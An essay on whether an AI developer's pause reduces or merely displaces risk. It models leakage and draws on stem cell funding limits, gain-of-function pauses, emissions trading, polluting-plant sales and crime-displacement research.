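Developers often claim less than this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. According to a Fudan University summary of an Anthropic report on a coordinated pause, the company thinks one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause. It could still reduce risk.

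The benefit of staying at the frontier could justify carrying on even when rivals would replace only part of the work. Let b be the risk that a developer's presence at the frontier removes elsewhere, as a share of the risk that its own activity adds. Carrying on is safer than stopping only if

b > 1 − k(L − s)

Suppose rivals are twice as dangerous and would replace 30% of the developer's work if it stopped, but would also follow its example and cut their own activity by an amount equal to 10% of that work. The right-hand side is then 1 − 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.6, so staying would reduce overall risk only if it let the developer remove more than 60% as much risk as its work creates. These values are invented, but they show how much risk a few useful safety papers would have to remove.

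Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others towards good practice more strongly, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. That harm should be counted in b. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic induces others to race too. If that effect is large enough, b is negative. Amodei also says that a company can raise standards to some extent without being in the lead, which weakens the case for staying there.

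A developer that relies on its influence also has to explain why rivals would copy its good practices but not its pauses. The obvious explanation is that a rival can adopt a testing procedure fairly easily, while a pause may lose it customers and let competitors get ahead. This is plausible, but it means that rivals' reactions depend on how much they would lose, so they might well copy a two-week pause but not a two-year one.

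### If every developer believes it

Two developers can't both be right that the other is less careful. Suppose B is one and a half times as dangerous as A per unit of activity. A may have a good reason to carry on, but B doesn't, because if B stopped, the risk from its work would fall by a third even if A took over all of it. But both can sincerely believe they are the more careful one, and if both act on that belief, neither stops.

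Even when the argument is sound, it is not an objection to developers stopping together. Suppose there are only two developers, equally careful, and each would take over 90% of the other's work. If one stopped alone, only a tenth of the risk from its work would disappear. If both stopped, all the risk from their work would disappear, because neither would take over the other's. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that survival depends on coordinating to slow down.

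Most of the people who make the argument also profit from it. Anthropic became a public company in November 2026, and the theory that it should stay at the frontier also implies that it should keep selling frontier models. An interested party can still be right, but outsiders have good reason to want their own estimates of L and k.

Defenders can point to sacrifices. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. Restraint may also cost companies less than they fear. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced the November delay. But one morning's trading is weak evidence about the eventual loss of customers.

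A maker of nerve gas with a ruthless competitor could also say that its own contribution is small, that someone else would do worse, and that it can do some good from the inside. The argument gets stronger as the competitor gets worse. A developer can limit the argument's force by setting a minimum standard that it won't lower, whatever its rivals do, as Anthropic has done with ASL-3. The developer must still decide where to set that minimum, and the argument doesn't help with that decision.

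### What happens and what one is responsible for

Philosophers were debating the same excuse about weapons research half a century ago. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with small children and poor health who can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but the colleague replies that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the work with more zeal.

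The example assumes everything that an AI developer would have to prove, namely that someone else will certainly do the work and will do it more dangerously. Lk is therefore above 1, and refusing makes matters worse. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would tell George to accept. Bernard Williams thought George would be right to refuse, because each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, as opposed to other people's. He argued that utilitarianism attacks George's integrity by requiring him to set aside his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best consequences.

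Jonathan Glover also discussed a scientist who develops such weapons, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), but gave consequences much more weight. Glover separates the excuse that someone else would do the same from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In the paper's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a difference that any villager could notice, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argues that each bandit has caused a hundredth of the harm.

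This is a good reply to Anthropic's old footnote, in which the company appealed to how small its own contribution was. If ten developers each add a tenth of the risk, all ten can truthfully call their share small. The reply is weaker against the claim that someone else will do it anyway, because a bandit who stays at home saves the villagers a hundred beans only if nobody takes his place. In such cases, Glover would have us consider the wider effects of refusing, including its influence on other people.

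Someone can be right to refuse a job even when total risk rises as a result. For example, an engineer deciding whether to join an AI company may reasonably give weight to what they would be helping to build. A government that wants to reduce total risk can't rely on that kind of reason, because if the risk moves to another developer, the first developer's restraint doesn't protect the people who are harmed.

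### Two refusals to supply the Pentagon

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

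Other companies took over the work. Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir, a data analysis company, had stepped in after Google left. In May 2024, the US Army gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System. Google had described its part as non-offensive, but in 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that the military had used Maven's tools to help find targets for air strikes in the Middle East.

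Google's largest rivals didn't follow its example. Within months, the leaders of Amazon and Microsoft publicly defended working with the military, and in February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons from its principles. L was eventually close to 1 and s close to zero. It is harder to say whether Google's exit caused the broader uses, since the Pentagon was expanding the project anyway and Google might have agreed to those uses had it stayed. Still, for more than six years Google's engineers worked under a public pledge not to build weapons, which was much of what the protesters wanted.

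In 2026, Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon but wanted its terms to rule out the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On February 27, after talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

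OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", but said that its contract also excluded mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Its published wording on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Days later, after public criticism, OpenAI said it had added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The replacement was very fast, but the dispute may have improved the terms. How much it improved them depends on how the Pentagon interprets the contract, which outsiders can't observe.

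Three days before the talks collapsed, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that less careful developers would otherwise set the pace. It could have used the same reasoning to justify accepting the Pentagon's terms, since a careful supplier might be safer than a careless one. It refused them, even though rivals were ready to take its place.

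## Where research went after moratoria and funding bans

The first premise of the argument for carrying on with a line of research is that others will take it up if a government or the scientists themselves stop it. Publication records can help test this, because scientists publish most of their results along with their names and addresses. The best data come from American stem cell research in the 2000s.

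### The American limits on stem cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, using money from the biotechnology company Geron because Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroyed human embryos. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for work on existing lines of these cells, but not for creating or studying new ones. Companies, donors and states could still pay for both. The limits lasted until March 2009.

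President Bush's 2001 policy on human embryonic stem cells was more generous than the policy of the 1990s, since it released the first federal grants for such research, but it was more restrictive than scientists had come to expect under President Clinton, whose administration had invited grant applications the year before. Mouse cells had also contaminated most of the approved lines, making them less useful for developing treatments. Anyone who wanted to study new lines with private money while keeping a federal grant had to run two physically separate laboratories.

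To estimate what would have happened without the policy, *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared how many American and foreign papers cited 16 founding papers on stem cells each year. It did the same for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 but that no funding rule affected. If science in general was spreading to other countries, the United States should have lost ground in both fields, so any extra loss in stem cells probably came from the policy.

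American output was 35 to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Output had already dropped by about half in 2001, and the policy announced that August came too late to explain much of that drop. Furman and colleagues think the uncertainty that followed the 2000 election may have discouraged scientists before the policy was announced.

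The 25 leading American research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but other institutions recovered only in part. Rich universities could find donors. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues held up well after 2001, while purely American papers declined more. Much of the work therefore stayed in the country with different funding, and some of the rest continued through partners abroad.

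Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the policy had no significant effect on the overall amount of American research. They identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and recorded each author's country. The United States accounted for 34% of these papers, compared with 34% of papers on RNA interference and 29% of those on other stem cells over the same years.

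Countries with permissive rules, such as Britain, Israel, Singapore and China, had 54% of embryonic stem cell research but 43% of other stem cell research. The American share hadn't fallen, so this doesn't appear to be displacement from the United States. The corresponding loss was in countries with stricter limits, including Germany, Italy and Japan, which had 28% of other stem cell research but 11% of embryonic stem cell research. Most of these countries made at least some of the research illegal. This pattern suggests that a legal ban reduces research within a country more than a limit on one source of money does, though cultural attitudes may explain part of the difference.

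State governments replaced some of the federal money, providing $250 million in 2007. Publication trends in states with and without state funding were similar until about 2007. After that, output rose steeply in the five states that had started funding early and fell in those that never did. California alone accounted for 30% of American publications. State money can't have started the recovery that Furman and colleagues found, because states didn't award their first grants for research projects until December 2005. Private donations are a better explanation for the early part of the recovery, and state funding for the later growth.

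### Why the two studies differ

The two studies differ mainly because of the years they cover and how they group them. Vakili and colleagues pooled twelve years of papers, and only 42 of the 1,847 appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe American shortfall in 2002 and 2003 would barely change the total. Furman and colleagues used data only through 2007 and estimated each year separately, so the early drop shows clearly in their results.

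The two studies also assigned papers to countries differently. Vakili and colleagues credited every country with an author on the paper, so a study led from Israel with one American author counted towards the American total. In their main analysis, Furman and colleagues used only the corresponding author's address. But when they counted papers with any American author, they found much the same decline and recovery, so the method of assigning papers explains less than the timing does.

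Both studies measure the whole field, but the policy mainly targeted derivation, the creation of new cell lines from embryos, which made up less than a tenth of the publications. Moon and Cho (2014), cited by Vakili and colleagues, found that American scientists did about 6% less derivation research than their overall record in the field would predict. From 2002 to 2005, the permissive countries' share of derivation research was almost 18% higher than their share of the field. An analyst who looked only at the whole field would have missed the displacement of the research the government wanted to stop.

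Some of this growth abroad seems to have been deliberate. Vakili and colleagues quote Dominique McMahon's interviews with people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil. Several in each country called it a strategic field to enter because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem cells. They felt that the political struggles elsewhere gave them a real chance to make a difference. Research could grow in these countries for this reason without any existing work moving there. The interviews don't show how much of the growth came from this motive, and these countries were also investing more in science generally.

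### Why shares can't give the world total

A country's share can fall because it does less or because others do more. Suppose that without a restriction, American and foreign laboratories would each publish 100 papers. Three very different outcomes would leave American output 40% below foreign output:

| Effect of the restriction | American papers | Foreign papers | World total | Leakage rate (L) |
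|---|---|---|---|---|
| American work falls and nobody responds | 60 | 100 | 160 | 0% |
| American work moves abroad | 75 | 125 | 200 | 100% |
| American work continues, but others see an opening | 100 | 167 | 267 | No cut to compare it with |

Comparing American with foreign output would give the same 40% shortfall in all three cases, even though the world total fell in the first, stayed the same in the second and rose in the third. A stable American share is just as ambiguous, because research could have slowed everywhere at once.

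One term in Furman and colleagues' calculations, which they interpret as worldwide stem cell research relative to RNA interference, showed no statistically significant change. This is some evidence against a very large rise or fall in the world total, but a comparison based on 16 founding papers could easily miss a moderate one. The comparison also assumes that the two fields would otherwise have grown at the same pace. That assumption is harder to defend for the world total than for the American position within each field, because one new method may catch on faster than another.

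So the stem cell studies can't supply a value for L. They show that well-funded scientists worked around a partial restriction within about three years, and that foreign groups did more of the restricted work while it lasted.

### The pause on gain-of-function funding

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed part makes viruses more harmful or more contagious, to help prepare for pandemics. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to change influenza, SARS or MERS viruses in these ways (U.S. Government, 2014). Agency heads could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government only asked scientists who already had grants, or whose money came from elsewhere, to pause their work.

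When the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research, it expected to agree on new rules within a year, but the pause lasted more than three. NIH, the main American funder of medical research, announced the end of the pause in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The pause had stopped 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The New York Times reported at the time that NIH had allowed ten exceptions. Officials still hadn't decided what to do about a handful of the influenza and MERS studies.

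A case-by-case review replaced the pause but handled only four proposals in seven years, according to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). Reviewers approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create the kind of enhanced pathogens the review was meant to cover. Some may have misunderstood the definition. If they did not, Epstein points out, most of the relevant research was escaping review.

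Nobody appears to have traced what happened to the 21 projects as Furman and colleagues traced stem cell papers, so the leakage rate and the number of scientists who moved, if any, are unknown. There was certainly capacity elsewhere. In *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) found that about half of some 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 had no American-affiliated researchers. But their count includes experiments that weaken pathogens and many others that the pause never covered, so it shows only that the general skills were widespread.

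People who suspect displacement often point to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where NIH funded research on modified bat coronaviruses. NIH judged that the pause did not cover the grant and that the later review did not cover its renewal, but it required the work to stop if the modified viruses grew beyond a set limit.

People disagree about whether NIH judged correctly, partly because the two sides define gain-of-function differently. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul used the term for any research that made a virus more harmful, while Anthony Fauci, then director of NIH's infectious disease institute, used it for research that required the special review. The origin of COVID-19 is also disputed. NIH says the viruses in its project were too genetically different to have become the pandemic virus, and Epstein finds no definitive evidence for either a laboratory or a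 natural origin.

Even a laboratory origin would not prove that the American pause caused the work. That would require evidence that, without the pause, the experiments would have taken place in the United States or not at all. An American grant to a foreign laboratory isn't enough, because funders support research abroad for many reasons, including that the viruses are found there.

### The American rules since 2025

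An executive order in May 2025 again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the suspension into a permanent funding ban. The ban applies to any biological agent, whereas the 2014 pause named three kinds of virus. Forty projects were still on hold in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site.

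The policy also closes some routes that the earlier pause left open. Federal money can't support life sciences research in "countries of concern", and research elsewhere abroad must meet American safety standards if it could pose a threat. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report relevant work they fund from other sources. Stem cell scientists changed funders openly, but this requirement would make it harder for scientists at a university that depends on federal grants to change funders in order to conceal dangerous work.

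A private company with no federal grants can still do the research, although the government says this could affect its eligibility for future grants and contracts. Officials are studying whether to regulate private work, which would require further legal action. The policy calls for all countries to stop, but the United States can't compel them to. Cutting funding to foreign laboratories also removes a means of influence, since NIH could attach conditions to the Wuhan grant only because it was paying for the work.

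In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology described the policy as a step towards bringing the rest of the world up to American standards, but would rather invest in safe facilities and training than prohibit research that helps to prevent and treat disease. It is too early to look for relocation of research in publication records. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue their guidance, and the suspension stays in force until they have issued it and set up the new reviews.

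### Two moratoria that scientists imposed on themselves

Displacement needs somebody outside the restriction who is able and willing to do the work. In two famous cases there was hardly anyone.

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about creating bacteria that could spread drug resistance or cancer. The signatories included many of the techniques' inventors, and scientists appear to have complied almost everywhere. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions that increased with the risk. NIH turned these precautions into guidelines the following year. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposed replacing the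 guidelines with rules covering all biohazards.

The moratorium itself seems to have caused little displacement, but the guidelines caused some. Stephen Hall's history *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes a race to produce human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert needed a maximum-containment laboratory to work with human DNA, so in 1978 it travelled to one at Porton Down, a British military site. A rival group working with Genentech, a new private company, built the gene chemically, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and succeeded first. Gilbert's experiments moved to a safer place than Harvard, as a safety rule can be meant to ensure, so the relative hazard k was probably below 1 in that instance.

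The second moratorium concerned H5N1, a strain of bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Two research groups had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to model transmission between humans. In January 2012, after a public outcry, 39 influenza researchers, including both groups' leaders, agreed to pause such work for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year.

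When the researchers ended the moratorium, they said some countries had met the conditions for restarting and others were close. The United States issued its funding rules about a month later, on February 21, 2013. Countries that finished their rules earlier could let their laboratories restart sooner, so national rules with different dates and standards replaced the shared moratorium.

Neither episode shows that voluntary restraint works in general. Berg's group and the influenza researchers asked for a delay, and most of the experiments they postponed were likely to happen eventually. The benefit came from the rules that governments and scientists wrote in the meantime. Competitors who ignored a moratorium would have risked their reputation and access to journals for a lead of a few months. If either group had asked for a permanent stop, some signatories might well have refused to sign.

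### Saying one would move and moving

Scientists often warn that they will leave when a government proposes to restrict research. Bressers, van den Elzen and colleagues (2019), in *Policy driven changes in animal research practices*, asked academics about this after the Dutch government set a goal of leading the world in animal-free innovation by 2025. Of 271 who worked with animals, most of them in the Netherlands, 46% said they would consider moving themselves or their research if their animal work were no longer allowed where they were. Another 23% said maybe, and 31% said no.

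This doesn't mean that L would be 46%. Considering a move is easy, but actually moving requires a job, a visa, money and often a partner willing to come. The question also described a complete ban on the respondent's own work, a much stronger measure than the goal itself. The survey team asked recipients to forward the invitation, so it doesn't know how many people ignored it, and those most upset by the policy may have been the most likely to respond. Scientists already working outside their native country were much more likely to consider leaving (67%, against 41% of those at home), perhaps because they had moved before.

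The figure could also be too low. Many of those who answered "no" or "maybe" explained that they would collaborate with institutes abroad instead. If a Dutch scientist stays in Utrecht but sends the experiments to a partner in another country, the research has moved, but a count of departing scientists would not record it.

Stem cell scientists show a similar gap between preferences and moves. Levine's *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (2012) found that permissive state laws strongly predicted where these scientists said they would like to work. They also had opportunities to move, since an earlier survey by Levine, quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), found that they were significantly more likely than other biomedical scientists to have received recent job offers. But the addresses on papers from 1998 to 2008 suggest that major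 changes in the law had only a small effect on where they went.

Some American stem cell scientists did leave. Roger Pedersen moved from the University of California, San Francisco, to Britain, citing political uncertainty, though he made the decision before Bush announced the funding policy. A few prominent departures can matter a good deal if those who leave have rare skills. But most American stem cell scientists didn't need to emigrate to get money or collaborators.

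### What made the research mobile

Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a funding restriction when their field is exciting, other money is available and they reject the reason for the restriction. All three conditions held for stem cell research. Frontier AI is also an exciting field, and it has even more access to other money. Private investors already pay for most frontier AI training, so a ban on federal grants alone would hardly affect the largest developers.

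The third condition only partly applies. Many stem cell scientists thought the limits were wrong, whereas many employees of frontier AI companies have signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Staff who agree with a restriction are less likely to look for a way around it, but their companies' investors and managers may still want to continue.

Moving AI training abroad takes more infrastructure than moving cell research. A courier can deliver cells to a foreign laboratory that has incubators and trained staff, but a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Once trained, however, a model is easier to move than cells, because anyone with access to its weights can copy them across a border in hours.

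Work could also shift faster in AI than it did in stem cell research. Harvard and other universities needed several years to raise money and build separate laboratories. A rival AI company that already has chips, engineers and a similar model can start competing for a paused developer's customers within days, and might win some of them during a six-week pause. Foreign stem cell researchers were in a weaker position than such a company in 2001, when only a handful of laboratories in the world could isolate and maintain the cells.

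Few organisations can train a frontier model, so a pause that covers most of them is easier to arrange, as it was with the influenza researchers. But those researchers risked little more than scientific priority, and they stopped for only a year. AI companies would also give up revenue, and governments might fear losing a military advantage. A pause as long as the stem cell limits, which lasted more than seven years, would give new developers time to build the capacity they lack today.

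## Measured displacement in emissions, factory sales and crime

Partly because governments have long kept records of emissions, factory pollution and crime, researchers have come closer to measuring a leakage rate for these than for stem cell research. Their results range from no displacement to almost complete displacement, so for AI the conditions behind each estimate matter more than the number.

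### Emissions trading

In an emissions trading system, a government caps the total emissions of a group of firms and requires them to hold permits, which they can buy and sell. The 38 systems that existed in 2025 covered only about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so a steelmaker that pays for permits may lose orders to one that doesn't.

Chen and colleagues found modelled leakage rates from −8% to 90% in their review, and calculated a mean of 27% across 25 modelling studies. At that rate, nearly three quarters of the cut in emissions would remain after leakage. They call the mean illustrative because the models cover different places, industries and rules.

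Across the models, leakage fell by nearly five percentage points for every ten extra percentage points of world emissions that a system covered. In a model by Paroussos and colleagues, leakage through lost orders drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's effort, because China is a large market and a major producer of energy-intensive goods. If AI is similar, binding the rival best placed to take over the work could do more to limit displacement than binding several weaker companies.

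Modelled leakage was also about nine points lower with protective measures such as a charge on the carbon content of imports. The level of the carbon price made almost no difference. A higher price may move more production, but it also cuts more emissions, so the ratio can stay about the same.

Leakage can also happen through prices, even when regulated firms lose no orders. When these firms burn less coal and gas, the world price of fuel can fall, and others then burn more. Similarly, if an AI developer pauses training and gives up its rented chips, computing time may get cheaper for developers still training.

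Leakage can be negative even if no cleaner technology spreads abroad. Regulated firms may draw labour and equipment away from unregulated ones to cut their own emissions, so emissions outside the system fall too. Companies may also change their practices at all their sites, as in Japan, where firms covered by the Tokyo and Saitama systems also cut emissions at their unregulated sites. In AI, the equivalent is a spread of restraint, s, that exceeds the leakage rate, L. A developer that paused training and hired its rivals' engineers to work on security might slow those rivals without persuading them to be more cautious.

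Most of these estimates come from models that simulate the same economy with and without a policy. This provides a counterfactual, but the results depend on assumptions, such as how readily customers switch to foreign suppliers. Studies done after a system has started use real records, but recessions and energy prices affect those records too. Chen and colleagues pooled the more reliable of these studies and found no significant effect on international trade. They also found no overall shift of emissions between branches of the same company, although there was one in China. But investment clearly moved away from the regulated areas. In China's pilot systems, this happened within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne.

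Models and records disagree for at least two reasons. The European Union gave vulnerable industries generous free permits during the years that most of the trade studies cover, so those industries had little cost to escape. Many models are also built on the assumption that capital can't move, which rules out the kind of leakage that is clearest in the records. Some of the investment studies count subsidiaries instead of tonnes of carbon dioxide, so they show where activity is heading but don't give a leakage rate. After an AI pause, an analyst who tracked only customers could similarly overlook a new data centre planned in another country.

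The comparison with AI is weakest on motive. A foreign steelmaker expands only to fill orders, but an AI company seeing a chance to overtake a leader that has paused might add more work than the leader gave up. However, far fewer firms can train a frontier model than can make steel, which should limit leakage for as long as other firms lack chips and staff. Carbon researchers also have a common unit, since a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, but nobody has such a unit for AI risk.

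### Factory sales

A company under pressure can sell a polluting factory to a less closely watched owner instead of closing it. *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) examines 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. Its pollution figures come from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories in certain industries must report their releases of more than 600 harmful chemicals.

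The index of pressure on each owner included whether environmental rating agencies covered the company, how much of it pension funds held, the politics of the area around its headquarters, and whether it had recently had an environmental incident. When the index rose by one standard deviation, a firm became 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant, but only 9 to 31% more likely to close a plant or do more to clean it up.

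On average, buyers were under less pressure than sellers. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be privately held, and rating agencies were 4.7 points less likely to cover them. These differences are small, so many plants must have gone to buyers under similar pressure to the sellers.

To find out whether the sales reduced pollution, Duchin and colleagues compared sold plants with plants in the same industry and state that never changed hands. Pollution followed the same path in both groups, in total and relative to output. The combined pollution of buyers and sellers, which would include any cuts at the plants sellers kept or at buyers' other sites, didn't fall either. Sold plants were as likely to stay open as unsold ones, so the sellers don't seem to have been selling factories that were about to close.

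L was about 1 because the plant carried on under its new owner. The relative hazard, k, was also about 1 because the plant polluted about as much per unit of output as before. Under the break-even rule, such a sale has no net effect. The new owners faced less scrutiny but were no dirtier, so a less visible AI developer is not necessarily more dangerous.

Of the three bodies of evidence, factory sales most closely match AI risk passing to a less scrutinised developer. The hazardous activity continues, but the public stops associating it with the company it was watching, and that company gets credit for improving. After a sale, the seller's environmental rating rose by 160% on average, and its chance of facing federal enforcement fell by about five percentage points, compared with an average chance of 7%. Many buyers were already the seller's suppliers or joint-venture partners, so the seller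 could keep using the plant's output. Moist (2025), in *The Pollution Shell Game*, quotes Xu as calling this a "cosmetic" redrawing of the firm's boundary. An AI company could do the same by moving a hazardous line of research to a small partner and licensing the results. Any safety rating that counted only the company's own work would then improve, even though total risk hadn't fallen.

Factory sales are still an imperfect analogy for AI. A factory's pollution depends heavily on its equipment, which the buyer inherits. AI risk depends more on staff, security and decisions about what to test. A new owner can change all of these quickly, so k could be well above or below 1.

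The study excluded private equity firms and other financial buyers, who may run plants differently, so its result may not apply to them. It also measured the effect of selling a plant, not the overall effect of environmental pressure. Pressure also led some firms to close or clean up plants, so it may have reduced pollution overall even though the sales didn't.

Berg, Ma and Streitz estimate in *Out of sight, out of mind* that asset sales since the Paris climate agreement have moved 369 million tonnes of carbon emissions to new owners, largely from Europe to the rest of the world. The sellers were mostly large European firms under pressure from investors. In *Brown Capital (Re)Allocation*, Darmouni and Zhang (2024) found what looked like similar displacement in the ownership of Europe's coal power plants. Private firms' ownership rose sharply after 2015 while stock-market investors' ownership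 fell, but the investors' decline came mostly from changes in how much the plants were running, not from sales to new owners.

### Crime prevention

If a burglar finds a new lock on one door, they might simply try the next. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tested this idea by reviewing 102 evaluations of projects that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. The evaluations included 572 separate checks for side effects. About 26% of the checks found displacement, and 27% found the opposite, that crime also fell among places or targets the project didn't protect. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by what offenders might change:

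| What offenders might change | Number of checks | Found displacement | Found spreading benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and spreading benefits were about equally common overall because so many of the checks were on place. In the other 300 checks, displacement was more common, at 28% against 17% for spreading benefits.

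None of these percentages is a leakage rate. Suppose four projects each prevent 100 burglaries. Nothing moves at three of them, but 60 burglaries reappear near the fourth. A quarter of the projects show displacement, but the leakage rate is 60 out of 400, or 15%. Guerette and Bowers could compare the amount of displacement with the reduction in crime in only 13 studies. In those, displacement between places was smaller than the reduction, so the projects still helped on average.

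Later reviews broadly agreed. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) combined 16 studies of policing focused on small areas and found that benefits were at least as likely to spread as crime was to move. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covered 43 studies of larger areas and also found that displacement was uncommon. But evaluators mostly look at neighbouring streets. As the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out, they can miss offenders who go to another jurisdiction or switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

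A large experiment in Bogotá was then much less encouraging. In 2016, the city increased policing and city services on high-crime streets, partly because researchers believed that the benefits would spread. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled patrols, better services, both or neither. Crime appears to have fallen modestly on the treated streets but moved nearby, especially property crime. The results rule out a total reduction of more than about 2%. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most earlier evaluations, though it comes from a single city. The leakage rate remains very uncertain because calculating it requires dividing by a small and uncertain reduction.

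Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) provides a leakage rate in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*. Lojack is a hidden radio device that helps police find a stolen car. Ford installed it in certain models in four Mexican states and advertised which models had it. Thefts of protected cars fell by 48%, or 119 a year, while thefts of the same models in other states rose by 22 a year. About 18% of the reduction had therefore moved to other states.

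The 18% figure doesn't include changes in thefts of other car models. The best estimates for those models were 298 fewer thefts a year in the four states and 42 more elsewhere, but neither was reliably different from zero. Leakage across all cars could therefore have been much higher than 18%, or negative.

In the United States, thieves couldn't tell which cars had the Lojack tracking device. Ayres and Levitt found in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* that car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was available. Those who installed it received less than a tenth of the total benefit, because it also protected other people's cars.

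Crime research probably understates how likely displacement would be in AI. Many offenders are opportunists, and a casual shoplifter who meets new security at the local supermarket is unlikely to travel to a distant one. AI companies have long-term plans, large budgets and investors who expect growth, so they are more like professional car thieves. Unlike burglars, they are also racing each other to a breakthrough, so one company's withdrawal could give the others a reason to hurry.

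### What makes leakage high or low

Low coverage raises leakage, and a rule that names individual companies but not their affiliates can cover less than it seems to. In *Regulating Conglomerates*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese programme that limited energy use at about 1,000 of the largest industrial consumers. These firms used about 16% less energy than comparable firms, but by producing less rather than by becoming more efficient. Their parent groups shifted 40% of the lost output to affiliates that the programme didn't cover. Unrelated competitors also expanded, so total output leakage was higher than 40%.

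Total energy use still fell by an estimated 4%. Regulating whole corporate groups would have increased the savings by a tenth with the same loss of welfare. An AI rule that applied only to the subsidiary that trains a model would leave a similar gap.

Leakage is also higher when activity can move easily. Electricity already flows between American states, and one model in Chen and colleagues' review of emissions trading estimated leakage from California's system at 45%. In Mexico, thefts of the affected Ford models rose by 156% in the unprotected states closest to the programme, with no clear change further away. Among Italian and German firms, investment moved more in industries that need less capital or can relocate easily. Some parts of AI work are also easier to move than others, so a restriction could displace sales well before it displaces large-scale training.

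Activity also moves only if someone still wants it. The Mexican thieves appear to have supplied a market for parts of particular models, which would explain why they looked for the same models elsewhere. In Bogotá, property crime seemed to move more easily than violent crime, and Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a lasting motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion. After policing and street closures disrupted a prostitution market in London, researchers found little evidence that the women had moved elsewhere, as many weren't committed to the trade and gave it up.

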